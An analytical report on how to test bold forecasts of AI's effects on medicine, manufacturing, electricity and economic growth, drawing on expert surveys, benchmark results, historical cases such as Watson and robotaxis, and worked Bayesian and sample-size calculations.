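In August and September 2025, 277 experts answered questions on science and medicine for the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025). The median expert expected AI to use 7% of US electricity in 2030 and 12% in 2040, up from about 1%. At today's level of generation, 7% is about 310 TWh a year. In Binder's first doubling, the US would add more than three times that much supply every year. The forecast covers only AI's demand for electricity, not whether AI will make it cheaper to supply.

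The experts disagreed much more about medicine. The institute asked what share of sales of recently approved US drugs would come from AI-discovered drugs in 2040. The median answer was 25%, but a quarter of the experts said about 50% or more, and another quarter said 10% or less. Across all the questions in the first three rounds, Murphy and colleagues attribute about half of the total variation to disagreement between experts and half to each expert's own uncertainty.

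The question counts only drugs discovered with AI methods available after 2022. That probably excludes zasocitinib, whose molecule dates from 2020, and rentosertib, which Insilico had designed by 2021. But a drug discovered in 2026 could reach patients well before 2040 even at today's pace, so the forecast could come true without faster trials. A high share would also be weak evidence of faster medical progress. If every company used AI to design its molecules, the share could approach 100% while the number of new drugs stayed the same.

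### Health under slow and rapid AI progress

In June and July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts what would happen if AI progress up to 2030 were slow or rapid, which makes this round more useful for testing the bold forecasts. The table gives the median expert's answers for each case, from *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*.

| Outcome | 2023 | Slow AI progress | Rapid AI progress |
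|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths a year from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria, 2050 | 2.5 million | 1.65 million | 500,000 |
| US life expectancy, 2100 | 79 years | 85 years | 95 years |

Rapid progress would therefore prevent more than a million deaths a year by 2050. Deaths would fall by about 6% a year, compared with 1.5% under slow progress. But half a million people would still die each year of infections that doctors can already prevent or treat. Many forecasters doubted that AI-discovered treatments would make much difference in the near term, because they blamed poverty and weak health systems for most of the deaths. Several thought AI might help more by making poor countries richer. Most of this is compatible with Amodei's forecast for infectious disease, which mainly concerns whether good treatments exist.

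The forecast for life expectancy is harder to reconcile with his. US life expectancy rose by about 13 years in the 77 years from 1946 to 2023. If AI progress is rapid, the experts expect it to rise only slightly faster, by 16 years in the next 77. At the postwar pace, a century of progress would add about 17 years. If AI brought about that much progress in the 2030s, life expectancy would pass 95 by about 2040 and could keep rising for the other 60 years to 2100. However, the experts seem to think that further gains are getting harder, because they expect only six more years under slow progress. On their figures, life expectancy in 2100 would be ten years higher with rapid AI progress than with slow progress.

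### Economic growth

In the same round, the median expert expected advanced economies to be growing by 5% a year in 2050 if AI progress was rapid, compared with about 2% over the past two decades, and gave a one-in-ten chance to growth of 10% or more. The median forecast for developing economies was growth of nearly 6%, compared with 4.4% in 2025. Some respondents thought robots would lead companies to move factories back to rich countries, which would deprive poorer countries of the usual route out of poverty.

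Economists expect less. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 69 economists, 52 specialists from AI companies and policy organisations, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. The median economist expected US growth of 2.5% a year, somewhat above most official forecasts. Economists also expected total factor productivity to stay close to its historical trend. On average they gave rapid AI progress by 2030 a 14% chance, and the median economist expected growth of 3.5% a year if it happened.

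| Forecast | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Economists, US, overall | 2.5% | 28 years |
| Economists, US in 2050, rapid AI progress | 3.5% | 20 years |
| LEAP experts, advanced economies in 2050, rapid AI progress | 5% | 14 years |
| Top of economists' 80% range for 2050, rapid AI progress | 7% | 10 years |
| LEAP experts' one-in-ten case for 2050, rapid AI progress | 10% | 7.3 years |
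| Binder, physical output after full automation | about 100% | about 1 year |

Even under rapid progress, the median forecasts are far below Binder's. Part of the gap may arise because he forecasts physical output instead of GDP, and because a boom in the 2030s could be over by 2050. But the AI in the economists' rapid scenario is close to what Binder assumes. It surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, and robots can help in any home or factory in the world. An ability counts only if AI provides it as cheaply and reliably as people do.

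It also weakens his complaint that economists deny the premise. Karger and colleagues traced most of the disagreement among experts to the economic effects of very capable AI, and less of it to how fast AI would improve. However, the researchers had reminded respondents that regulation, social norms and practical difficulties might delay the use of such AI. An economist could therefore accept that robots will be able to run factories and still doubt that companies will let them do so by 2050.

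The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* reports that economists gave several familiar reasons: slow adoption, work that still needs people, and the years it takes to build power stations, data centres and robot factories. Some economists also expected ageing populations, falling immigration, trade wars and political instability to offset part of the gains. Others pointed out that no developed economy has sustained double-digit growth.

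The time needed to build power stations is a good reason to expect little change by 2030, but a weaker one for 2050, because twenty years is long enough to build a great deal, as China has shown. The lack of a precedent is also weak evidence, since no economy has ever had robots that could do nearly all industrial work. Slow adoption is a better argument, because even a tenfold rise in output would mean growth of only about 6% a year if it took as long as the electrification of factories. That is close to the LEAP median.

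Some economists considered more extreme outcomes, in which war, social collapse or mass departure from the workforce could reduce output. The respondents with the highest growth forecasts tended to expect scientific breakthroughs that would outweigh every obstacle. The economists' 80% range for growth under rapid progress runs from 1% to 7%, so they are much less certain about it than one would infer from the median alone.

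### The dispute over the 23% figure

LEAP's best-known result is hard to interpret. The institute asked experts what percentage of LEAP panellists would choose each scenario in 2030. In November 2025 Murphy and colleagues reported the result as a probability, saying that the average expert saw a 23% chance that the world in 2030 would most closely match the rapid scenario. An online post, *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025), pointed out that a predicted share of votes is not a probability.

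Suppose an expert thinks there is a 10% chance of rapid progress. If it happens, she expects 80% of panellists to recognise it. If it doesn't, she still expects 10% of them to choose "rapid". Her best estimate of the vote is

0.10 × 80% + 0.90 × 10% = 17%

which is well above the 10% she believes. Someone who was certain that progress would be moderate might also answer 17%, if he expected the panel to disagree about what had happened.

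The institute changed its wording after the criticism, and now reports that the average expert thinks 23% of panellists will choose the rapid scenario. It defended the question because a vote in 2030 can be scored, whereas nobody can check a private opinion about which scenario came true. That is a reasonable defence, but the answers still don't show how likely experts think the rapid scenario is. At least one superforecaster on the panel said he had misread the question, and others probably did too, so the 23% may mix answers to two different questions.

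The economists' 14% does not have this problem, because Karger and colleagues asked respondents for their own probabilities. But it is the chance that "rapid" will be the closest of three descriptions, which is higher than the chance that everything in that description will come true. The choice of scenarios may also influence the answers. Even in the slow scenario, AI does half of the freelance programming jobs that take a skilled person a day, and robots can unload dishwashers in some homes, so respondents who expected less than that had no scenario that matched their view.

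Surveys of experts have other weaknesses, including biased selection and anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one has just seen (*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, 2026). Anchoring could have arisen in LEAP, for example, when the institute told panellists that people used generative AI in about 2% of US working hours. The median expert predicted 18% for 2030, a ninefold rise. Researchers later revised the starting figure to about 4%, which makes the predicted rise closer to fourfold. Nobody knows what the experts would have predicted if they had seen the revised figure.

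### Underestimating AI on tests

LEAP is too new for anyone to score most of its forecasts, but several about AI's own abilities already look too low.

| Measure | Median expert forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), difficult programming problems | 14% in 2026, 33% by the end of 2030 | 33% soon after the survey |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 |
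| FrontierMath, research-level mathematics | 75% by 2030 on the three easier tiers | 97.6% on the hardest tier in September 2026 |

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached the programming score expected for 2030 soon after the survey ended in December 2025. The test had only 15 problems, and GPT-5.2 solved five of them (33%). A reader noted that earlier models had together solved three, which makes the jump less dramatic. But an earlier study by the institute also found that experts and superforecasters had underestimated progress on three other tests.

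The forecast for software tasks was better, though probably still too low. The research organisation METR measures such tasks by how long they take a skilled person. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the Forecasting Research Institute reports that the best AI could handle 1.5-hour tasks when the survey opened in April 2026. An early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos had nearly reached the level forecast for December before the survey closed. Epoch AI, which runs the FrontierMath test, declared the test's hardest tier saturated in September after OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected set of problems.

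The experts have changed their view of AI's wider effects only a little. In 2025 and 2026, LEAP panellists rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where level 8 is a technology like electricity and level 9 is one like agriculture. Among experts who answered both times, the average rose from 7.86 to 8.06. The small change could reflect stubbornness, or it could reflect a belief that the main obstacles lie outside the AI. The record of forecasts about AI in hospitals and on roads gives that belief some support.

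### Radiologists, Watson and driverless cars

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who later shared the Nobel Prize in Physics, said "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it was obvious that AI would do better than radiologists within five years, though he said it might take ten. The ten years have now passed. US hospitals offered a record number of training places in radiology in 2025, and many had trouble filling radiologist jobs. Hinton told the *New York Times* that year that he had been talking only about reading images, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

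The Swedish breast-screening trial supports part of that defence, because AI nearly halved the number of readings but did not fully replace radiologists. Radiologists also talk to other doctors, perform procedures and take responsibility for mistakes, and demand for scans has kept growing. Hinton's forecast about reading images has come partly true, but the advice he based on it was wrong.

IBM's Watson for Oncology failed more completely. After its Watson computer won the television quiz *Jeopardy!* in 2011, IBM worked with leading cancer hospitals on systems to recommend treatments. MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas spent about $62 million on one and shelved it without using it to treat patients. In 2018 the medical news site STAT reported on internal IBM documents that described "unsafe and incorrect" recommendations. IBM later stopped selling Watson for Oncology, and in 2022 it sold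 much of its health business to an investment firm, which renamed it Merative.

Watson provides weaker evidence about adoption than radiology does, because doctors had good reason to reject a system that lacked abilities IBM had promised. Today's language models are far more capable, so Watson's failure is a poor guide to how well they would do. It is more useful for judging how far to trust a company's announcements about a product that no one has tested on patients.

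Driverless cars have arrived, but later than forecast. In 2019 Elon Musk predicted that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road in 2020. At the start of 2026 Waymo, the leading US operator, had about 3,000 cars carrying paying passengers without a driver in several cities. The median LEAP expert expects driverless cars to provide 20% of US ride-hailing trips by 2030, up from 0.27% in late 2024. Their share would have to double about once a year to reach that level. One superforecaster, interviewed in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, compared the technology to a battery that charges quickly and discharges slowly, because companies have to expand city by city and satisfy each set of regulators.

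Some writers draw a general rule from such cases. The journalist Timothy B. Lee, in Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, says he learned from reporting on self-driving cars and pavement robots that "these things always take longer than you think". His median estimate for AI that could sustain itself without people is 50 years. In the same discussion, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra thought such AI was more likely than not within ten years. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argues that every technology that reshaped the world economy needed more than 50 years of continuous large-scale use.

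Three well-known disappointments are not enough to establish a rule, because people remember failed predictions better than modest ones that came true. Some physical technologies have also spread much faster than experts expected. For years the IEA's main scenarios showed yearly solar installations growing slowly or staying flat, but installations rose many times over. Researchers developed COVID-19 vaccines in less than a year, although many experts had thought even 18 months was optimistic.

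Solar panels spread quickly because factories could make millions of identical ones, and each panel works without interpreting its surroundings. A driverless car has to deal safely with whatever happens on the street, and a radiology system has to deal safely with whatever disease a patient has. Factories could probably mass-produce humanoid robots as fast as they did solar panels, but a robot working unsupervised in an unfamiliar factory faces much the same problem as a driverless car.

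## How to test the forecasts

Anyone could score Hinton's forecast about radiologists, because he named an outcome and gave a number of years. Most forecasts about AI in medicine, industry and energy leave something out. For a fair test, both sides have to agree on five things before they see the result:

- The condition. If a forecast applies only once powerful AI exists, somebody must decide when that has happened.
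- The measure. "Medical progress" has to become a number, such as the share of drugs that succeed in Phase II.
- The baseline, or what that number would be without the AI effect.
- The date on which to look.
- A way to tell AI's part from everything else that changed in the meantime.

### Measures, baselines and causes

People who choose a measure after seeing the results can usually find one that suits them. Shimabukuro (2026), in an essay written with ChatGPT's help, describes how Cambridge researchers used AI to reanalyse a finished Alzheimer's trial. In patients at an early, slowly progressing stage, the drug had slowed mental decline by 46%. The effect may be real, but only a new trial in such patients could confirm it, because a drug that does nothing has a 64% chance of looking statistically significant in at least one of 20 separate subgroups.

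A measure can also be easy to count without tracking the outcome that was forecast. According to Shimabukuro, the FDA handled more than 500 submissions with AI components between 2016 and 2023. That number could rise tenfold without patients living longer, because most of the AI supported tasks such as trial design and manufacturing.

The choice of baseline can change the conclusion. *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?*, the first count of such drugs' results, found a Phase II success rate of about 40% across ten trials and called it comparable to the historical average. The data firm PitchBook compared the same rate with an average of 29% and found an improvement, according to BioSpace's *AI-Enabled Clinical Improvements Confirm Biotech Hype as Success Rates Rise*. ProMarket took 40% as the ordinary rate and concluded that AI had made almost no difference to clinical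 trials. Even against PitchBook's baseline, four successes in ten trials are weak evidence of improvement, because if the true rate were 29%, four or more would succeed about a third of the time.

The choice of baseline also matters for cancer deaths. Amodei uses a fall in death rates of about 2% a year. Shimabukuro cites the American Cancer Society's figure that the US rate is 34% below its 1991 peak, which works out at about 1.3% a year. If these trends continued from 2026 to 2032, death rates would fall by 11% and 8% respectively. A fall of 11% would therefore look like faster progress only against the 1.3% baseline.

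A comparison group helps to separate the effect of AI from other causes. Suppose AI-designed drugs took 7.5 years to get through trials and review in 2026 and 5 years in 2032, while the time for other drugs fell from 7.5 years to 6.5. New FDA rules and other shared changes would explain about one year of the reduction, leaving 1.5 years attributed to AI. That estimate would still be too high if companies used AI mainly on easy targets. A large drug company could avoid this problem by randomly assigning similar projects to teams with and without the newest systems. It would have to start soon, while there are still teams without AI to compare against.

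### Whether powerful AI has arrived

In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had developed with the company's Claude model. The hypothesis is an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. Two organisations that maintain the proof-checking language Lean and its library certified the proof a day later, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Proving unsolved theorems is one of Amodei's examples of what powerful AI can do.

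Alpöge still had an important part in the proof. By his account, he steered the project towards a promising approach, and Claude then made technical advances beyond his command of the subject. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a proof, has not decided whether to pay him. Its president said that the rules dated from "a pre-AI era". The judges are unsure even though the prize has written rules and a machine can check the answer, so it would be much harder to judge whether an AI is "smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields".

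Earlier in 2026, Public Knowledge Project's *Dario Amodei, The Adolescence of Technology* assessed AI on five properties. It found that AI already worked much faster than people in some areas and was making good progress with digital tools, but that broad intelligence, long independent work and coordination between many copies were still significant obstacles. The table updates that assessment and covers all six properties on Amodei's list.

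| Property | Evidence by late 2026 | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields | Major part in proving the Riemann hypothesis; no equally clear result in most other fields | In parts of mathematics |
| Can use every channel open to a remote worker, with more skill than the best people | Operates computers and plans experiments, with uneven reliability | Partly |
| Works alone for hours, days or weeks | 80% success on three-hour software tasks in May; newer models probably manage longer ones | For hours, but not clearly for weeks |
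| Operates robots and laboratory equipment | Runs some automated laboratories, often with expert supervision | Partly |
| Runs in millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed | Reads and writes very fast; no agreed count of copies | Unclear |
| Copies work separately or together | Groups of models already divide up laboratory work | Partly |

If all six properties are necessary, powerful AI had not arrived by early December 2026. People who follow the field closely seem to agree. On 19 November, Zvi wrote in the weekly newsletter *AI #195* that AI able to do all remote work might or might not arrive within a year. According to *AI #191*, 58% of Anthropic's staff expected Claude to make a discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize by 2027, which suggests they didn't think it had made one yet.

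The properties also may not arrive together. In *AI #197*, Zvi judged OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to be more intelligent than its predecessors but less useful in many ways. Someone who looked only at hard problems would therefore start counting the forecast period earlier than someone who looked at ordinary work.

Amodei's own standard varies. In his January 2026 essay, he repeats his 2024 definition, which requires AI to outperform a Nobel Prize winner in most fields. But he also asks readers to imagine 50 million people "much more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, statesman, or technologist", which is a higher standard.

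### How a forecast without a starting date avoids refutation

The 5 to 10 years in Amodei's forecast start only when powerful AI arrives, so people can easily test it against the wrong years. Shimabukuro asked whether the world was on course to meet Amodei's main medical goals by 2028 to 2033 and answered no. But Amodei wrote in October 2024 that, on an aggressive timeline, the goals might be met 7 to 12 years from then, in 2031 to 2036, so Shimabukuro's answer could be correct without counting against the forecast.

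If nearly everyone still had the same diseases in 2036, a defender of the forecast could say that powerful AI had arrived only in 2030, so the deadline was 2040. In 2040 the defender could move the starting date again.

The judges must decide whether the forecast's condition has been met by using evidence other than the predicted results, such as tests of mathematics, software and laboratory planning. Otherwise, if AI had not cured Alzheimer's, a defender could say that it was therefore not smarter than the best biologists and that the forecast period had never begun, which would make the forecast true by definition.

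The Forecasting Research Institute counts artificial general intelligence as having arrived when more than half of its LEAP panellists agree that it exists. To qualify, a system must be commercially available and cost no more than five times as much as human labour. It must also outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. This standard requires less ability than Amodei's but covers more occupations and limits cost. The panel could be wrong, but its vote would settle the starting date. If the vote came in 2050, the panel's median year, Amodei's compressed century would be due between 2055 and 2060.

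Forecasters should also state how likely they think the condition is by a given date. A common way to score such a forecast is the Brier score:

penalty = (stated probability − result)²

The penalty is the square of the difference between the forecast probability and the result, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose one person gives a 70% chance that the panel will recognise AGI by 2030, and another gives 10%. If the panel doesn't, the first person's penalty is 0.49 and the second's is 0.01. If it does, their penalties are 0.09 and 0.81. Someone who says only that AGI could come soon or much later never receives a penalty, because they have given no probability to score.

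Researchers can test part of the medical forecast before anyone agrees that powerful AI has arrived. If a shortage of talent limits biology, AI that is better than today's but below Amodei's threshold for powerful AI should speed up discovery somewhat. If AI did half of biologists' work and the rate of major discoveries did not change, that would count against his reasoning, though not decisively.

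### How far one result should change anyone's mind

A result is useful to the extent that the two views gave it different probabilities. The likelihood ratio measures this:

likelihood ratio = probability of the result if the fast view is right / probability if the slow view is right

The updated odds are the odds held before the result multiplied by this ratio. Odds of 1 to 4, for example, mean a 20% chance that the fast view is right.

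FDA approval of Takeda's psoriasis pill zasocitinib would provide almost no evidence about whether the fast or slow view of AI is right. The pill's Phase III results were good, so both sides should expect approval. If the fast view gives approval a 95% chance and the slow view 93%, the likelihood ratio is 0.95 / 0.93 = 1.02. A reader who thought the two views equally likely would raise the probability of the fast view from 50% to 50.5% after approval.

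A large set of Phase II results could teach much more. Suppose the fast view predicts that 60% of AI-designed drugs will succeed and the slow view predicts 40%. Each success is 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5 times as likely on the fast view, and each failure is 1.5 times as likely on the slow view. The ratio for a whole set of trials is therefore

1.5^(successes − failures)

With 30 successes and 20 failures, the likelihood ratio is 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1 in favour of the fast view. A reader who began by giving the fast view a 20% chance would end at about 94%. With 4 successes and 6 failures, as in the first count of AI drugs, the ratio is 1.5⁻², or about 2 to 1 in favour of the slow view, and the same reader would end at 10%.

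These ratios compare only the two views in the calculation. If companies that use AI also choose unusually easy targets, their drugs might succeed 60% of the time even though AI contributed nothing. The 30 successes would then fit that explanation as well as they fit the fast view.

The calculation also shows how much a vague condition weakens a test. Suppose that, if powerful AI has arrived, the fast view gives only a 5% chance that US electricity generation will still be growing slowly in 2032, while the slow view gives 95%. Slow growth would then favour the slow view by 19 to 1. But if there is a 50% chance that the condition has not been met, and growth would be slow in 95% of those cases, the fast view's probability rises to

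0.5 × 5% + 0.5 × 95% = 50%

The ratio falls from 19 to 1 to about 2 to 1, although the electricity figures are the same.

### How many trials a test needs

Statisticians choose the size of a study so that it will probably detect a difference if there is one. To tell a success rate p₁ from a known rate p₀, the approximate number of drug programmes is

n = ((1.96 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀))²

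The 1.96 sets the chance of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 sets the chance of detecting a real difference at 80%. For rates of 40% and 60%, both square roots are about 0.49, so the required sample size, n, is about 47.

| Comparison | Programmes needed |
|---|---|
| 60% against a known 40% | 47 |
| 50% against a known 40% | about 190 |
| 40% against a known 29% | about 140 |
| 60% against 40%, with both rates measured | 97 in each group |

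The third row applies to PitchBook's claim, which rested on ten trials instead of 140. The last row is probably the most realistic for a fair test, because it compares drugs from the same years. These numbers hold only if each programme succeeds or fails independently. Several drugs aimed at the same target may all fail for the same reason, so a real study would need larger numbers.

Small studies can also give misleading results. If the true success rate were 60%, a sample of ten programmes would still have four or fewer successes about one time in six.

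### The delay between invention and results

Trials and review usually take 7 to 8 years, so most drugs approved in 2030 will have entered human trials around 2022 or 2023. Researchers will have chosen the drugs' targets even earlier. A flat number of approvals in 2030 would therefore be weak evidence about what AI could invent in 2029.

According to Shimabukuro, 158 candidate treatments for Alzheimer's were in trials in 2026, including 36 in Phase III. If powerful AI had not arrived by then, it designed none of these candidates, and nearly any Alzheimer's drug approved by 2030 will be one of them.

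Suppose instead that researchers start looking for a drug in January 2028 with the help of powerful AI. The table compares today's pace for a drug found with AI, estimated from rentosertib's early stages, with the pace Amodei considers possible.

| Stage | At today's pace | At Amodei's pace |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate chosen | Mid-2029 | 2028 |
| Phase I complete | Mid-2030 | 2029 |
| Phase II results | About 2032 | 2029 |
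| Approval | About 2037 | 2029 or 2030 |

The number of drug candidates is the earliest measure to watch, but it is weak evidence because both sides expect AI to help with design. Success in Phase II trials is stronger evidence about whether AI can model disease accurately. The time from first human dose to approval would be stronger evidence still, because the two sides disagree about it most.

One early result from 2026 comes from a vaccine trial by the University of Cambridge and the company DIOSynVax. Shimabukuro reports that 39 healthy volunteers received a vaccine designed entirely by computer simulation. The vaccine produced immune responses to several coronaviruses, including some found in bats. This is a good sign for vaccine design, but the trial did not measure whether the vaccine prevents disease.

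Analysts who study drug development times should follow every drug that entered trials in a given year and count how many won approval within four years. Averaging the times of approved drugs alone would make development look too quick, because the slower drugs would not yet be in the data. Of the drugs that enter trials in 2028, for example, only the fastest can win approval by 2032.

Factories and power stations also face delays. *The AI Industrial Explosion* calculates that construction, machinery, metals, vehicles and electronics would together rise from about 10% of US output to 62% in the steady state. That shift would have to begin early in the build-out, so an industrial explosion should be visible in these industries before it is visible in total output.

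### Nordhaus's tests for the whole economy

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2017), the Yale economist William Nordhaus proposed a set of tests for accelerating growth, whose results economists could keep updating. By "singularity" he meant growth of more than 20% a year. In his model, this happens if computers and software can readily replace other inputs, so that quickly improving machines make up more and more of the economy.

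| What Nordhaus tested | What he found for the US |
|---|---|
| Whether capital easily replaces labour | Ambiguous |
| Whether productivity growth is rising | No; it peaked in the 1950s and was 1.0% a year in 2000–2014 |
| Whether owners of capital receive a rising share of income | Yes, but slowly |
| Whether capital is growing ever faster relative to output | No |
| Whether computers, software and similar assets are a rising share of capital | Yes, but slowly |
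| Whether poor measurement hides fast growth outside the computer industry | No |

In Nordhaus's simulation, growth passes 20% a year when capital receives about 80% of national income. Capital's share had been rising by nearly half a percentage point a year since 2000. At that rate it would reach 80% in 2100, give or take 20 years. He concluded that the singularity was not near.

His scoreboard is useful because rising productivity has many possible causes. If productivity growth, capital's share and the amount of capital all rose together, a shift to self-reproducing machines would be a more convincing explanation than if only one rose.

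The negative results were only weak evidence against the AI forecasts. Someone who expected machines to replace nearly all labour in the 2030s would also have expected slow productivity growth before 2015, so the likelihood ratio was close to 1. Extending old trends cannot reveal a change that begins only when machines reach a new level of ability. If the same tests were still negative five years after AI became able to do nearly all work, that would be strong evidence for the view that change will be slow.

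### Why to count physical output as well as GDP

Suppose goods that machines can make account for 20% of spending and services provided by people account for the rest. Over ten years the output of these goods rises tenfold while their prices fall by 90%, so people still spend 20% of their money on them. The quantity of services does not change. Statisticians weight each kind of output by its share of spending, so real GDP would rise by a factor of about

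10^0.2 = 1.58

In this case GDP grows by 4.7% a year, while the output of machine-made goods grows by 26%. This would look like a healthy boom judged by GDP alone, but the industrial transformation would show up in tonnes of steel, numbers of robots and terawatt-hours of electricity.

Physical measures can mislead too. ENIAC, an early electronic computer, used about 150 kilowatts. Nordhaus estimates that the energy needed for each operation has since fallen by a factor of roughly 10 trillion. Anyone who measured computing by its electricity use would have missed nearly all of that progress. A better drug or a longer-lasting machine might also add nothing to steel or power statistics. The two kinds of measure have different weaknesses, so a fair test should include both.

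### Indicators for 2028 and 2032

The fast view in the table below assumes that AI meets Amodei's definition by the end of 2027, and that robots can do nearly all factory work by the end of 2028. These dates are close to the earliest Amodei allows, and Binder has not endorsed them. If the condition is met later, the fast view's predictions move later by the same number of years. The slow view assumes that AI keeps improving but that adoption takes decades.

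Each prediction cell gives the 2028 value, then the 2032 value. An asterisk marks a threshold that is original to this report. The other predictions come from published forecasts or extend current trends.

| Indicator | Data source | Latest value | Slow view | Fast view | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine: Phase II success of AI-designed drugs | Trial registries and company reports | 4 of 10 | 40%; 40% | 40%*; 60%* | Easy targets, quietly dropped programmes |
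| Medicine: share of drugs approved within four years of first human dose | Trial registries and FDA approvals | No regular series | About 1%*; 2%* | About 1%*; over 20%* | Epidemics, looser approval rules |
| Medicine: US cancer death rate, compared with 2026 | National death records | 34% below 1991 peak | 3–4% lower; 8–11% lower | 3–4% lower; over 20% lower* | Less smoking, earlier screening |
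| Manufacturing: robots at work | International Federation of Robotics | 5 million worldwide | 6.5 million; 9 million worldwide | 6.5 million worldwide; over 20 million in the US alone | Display robots, remote operators |
| Manufacturing: general-purpose robots per human attendant | Factory audits | No public series | Under 8*; 8* | 8*; 80* | Demonstrations, unusually simple tasks |
| Manufacturing: construction, machinery, metals, vehicles and electronics as a share of US output | Bureau of Economic Analysis | About 10% in 2017 | 10%; 10–12%* | 12%*; over 20%* | Data-centre building, falling prices |
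| Energy: US electricity generation | Energy Information Administration | 4,400 TWh a year | 4,600; 5,000 | 4,600; 9,000 | Demand from data centres |
| Energy: gas turbines made by GE Vernova | Company reports | 30 GW a year planned by 2030 | Under 30 GW; 30–40 GW* | Under 30 GW*; over 100 GW* | A switch to solar or nuclear power |
| Economy: US GDP growth | Bureau of Economic Analysis | About 2% a year over two decades | 2.5%; 2.5% | 3–5%*; 10–20% | Recovery from recession, investment booms |
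| Economy: capital's share of US income | Bureau of Labor Statistics | About 40% in 2015 | Up 0.5 points a year at both dates | Up 0.5 points a year*; up 2 or more* | Housing, income of the self-employed |

The cancer threshold assumes that death rates fall by 2% a year until 2030 and then fall five times as fast, which is the bottom of Amodei's range. Death rates in 2032 would then be about 25% below their 2026 level, so the 20% threshold allows for some delay. The electricity figure applies Binder's four-year doubling from the end of 2028. The thresholds for human attendants come from the earlier example of robots that succeed 99% or 99.9% of the time.

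Under the two views, most indicators would have nearly the same values in 2028. Robot reliability and early drug trials would be more informative that year than GDP or death rates. Nobody regularly publishes the two most revealing series, four-year approval rates and the number of robots per attendant. Trial registries already contain most of the data for the first, but factory owners would have to agree to share the data for the second.

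The rows test different claims, so they should not be combined into a single score. Related indicators also aren't independent evidence. If robots, electricity and heavy industry grew together, multiplying their likelihood ratios would count much of the same evidence three times.

### Results that would count against each view

If an agreed panel decided by the end of 2027 that powerful AI had arrived, these results would count heavily against the fast view of medicine:

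- By 2033, AI-designed drugs from after that date still succeed in about 40% of at least 47 Phase II programmes.
- Fewer than 5%* of drugs that entered human trials in 2028 have won approval by the end of 2032, even though companies and regulators have tried to speed up the process.

For industry, the condition must also include robots that can do nearly all factory work at a competitive cost. If such robots existed by the end of 2028 and US electricity generation was still below 5,500 TWh* in 2032, that would be strong evidence against Binder's forecast of the build-out. His calculation of what an automated economy could physically achieve might still be right, because people could have chosen to consume more or to refuse permits. But his argument that competition would overcome such obstacles would be much less convincing.

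The slow view would be in trouble if any of these happened by 2032:

- Drugs for common chronic diseases repeatedly go from first human dose to approval in under three years*, without an epidemic or a large fall in safety standards.
- The number of general-purpose robots doing paid factory work doubles every year for three years*, starting from at least a million*, and one person can look after dozens of them.
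- A rich country increases its electricity generation by 15% a year for three years running*.
- US GDP grows by more than 7% a year for three years*, without a preceding slump.

The electricity test specifies a rich country because China has already reached 15% a year while catching up with richer economies. The GDP test uses the top of the economists' 80% range for 2050 under rapid AI progress, so passing it by 2032 would surprise even many people who expect capable AI.

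A result between the two predictions could count against both. If US electricity generation grew by 6% a year from 2026, it would reach about 6,200 TWh in 2032, well above the slow view's 5,000 but far below the fast view's 9,000. A forecaster who had predicted 6,200 would deserve more credit than either side.
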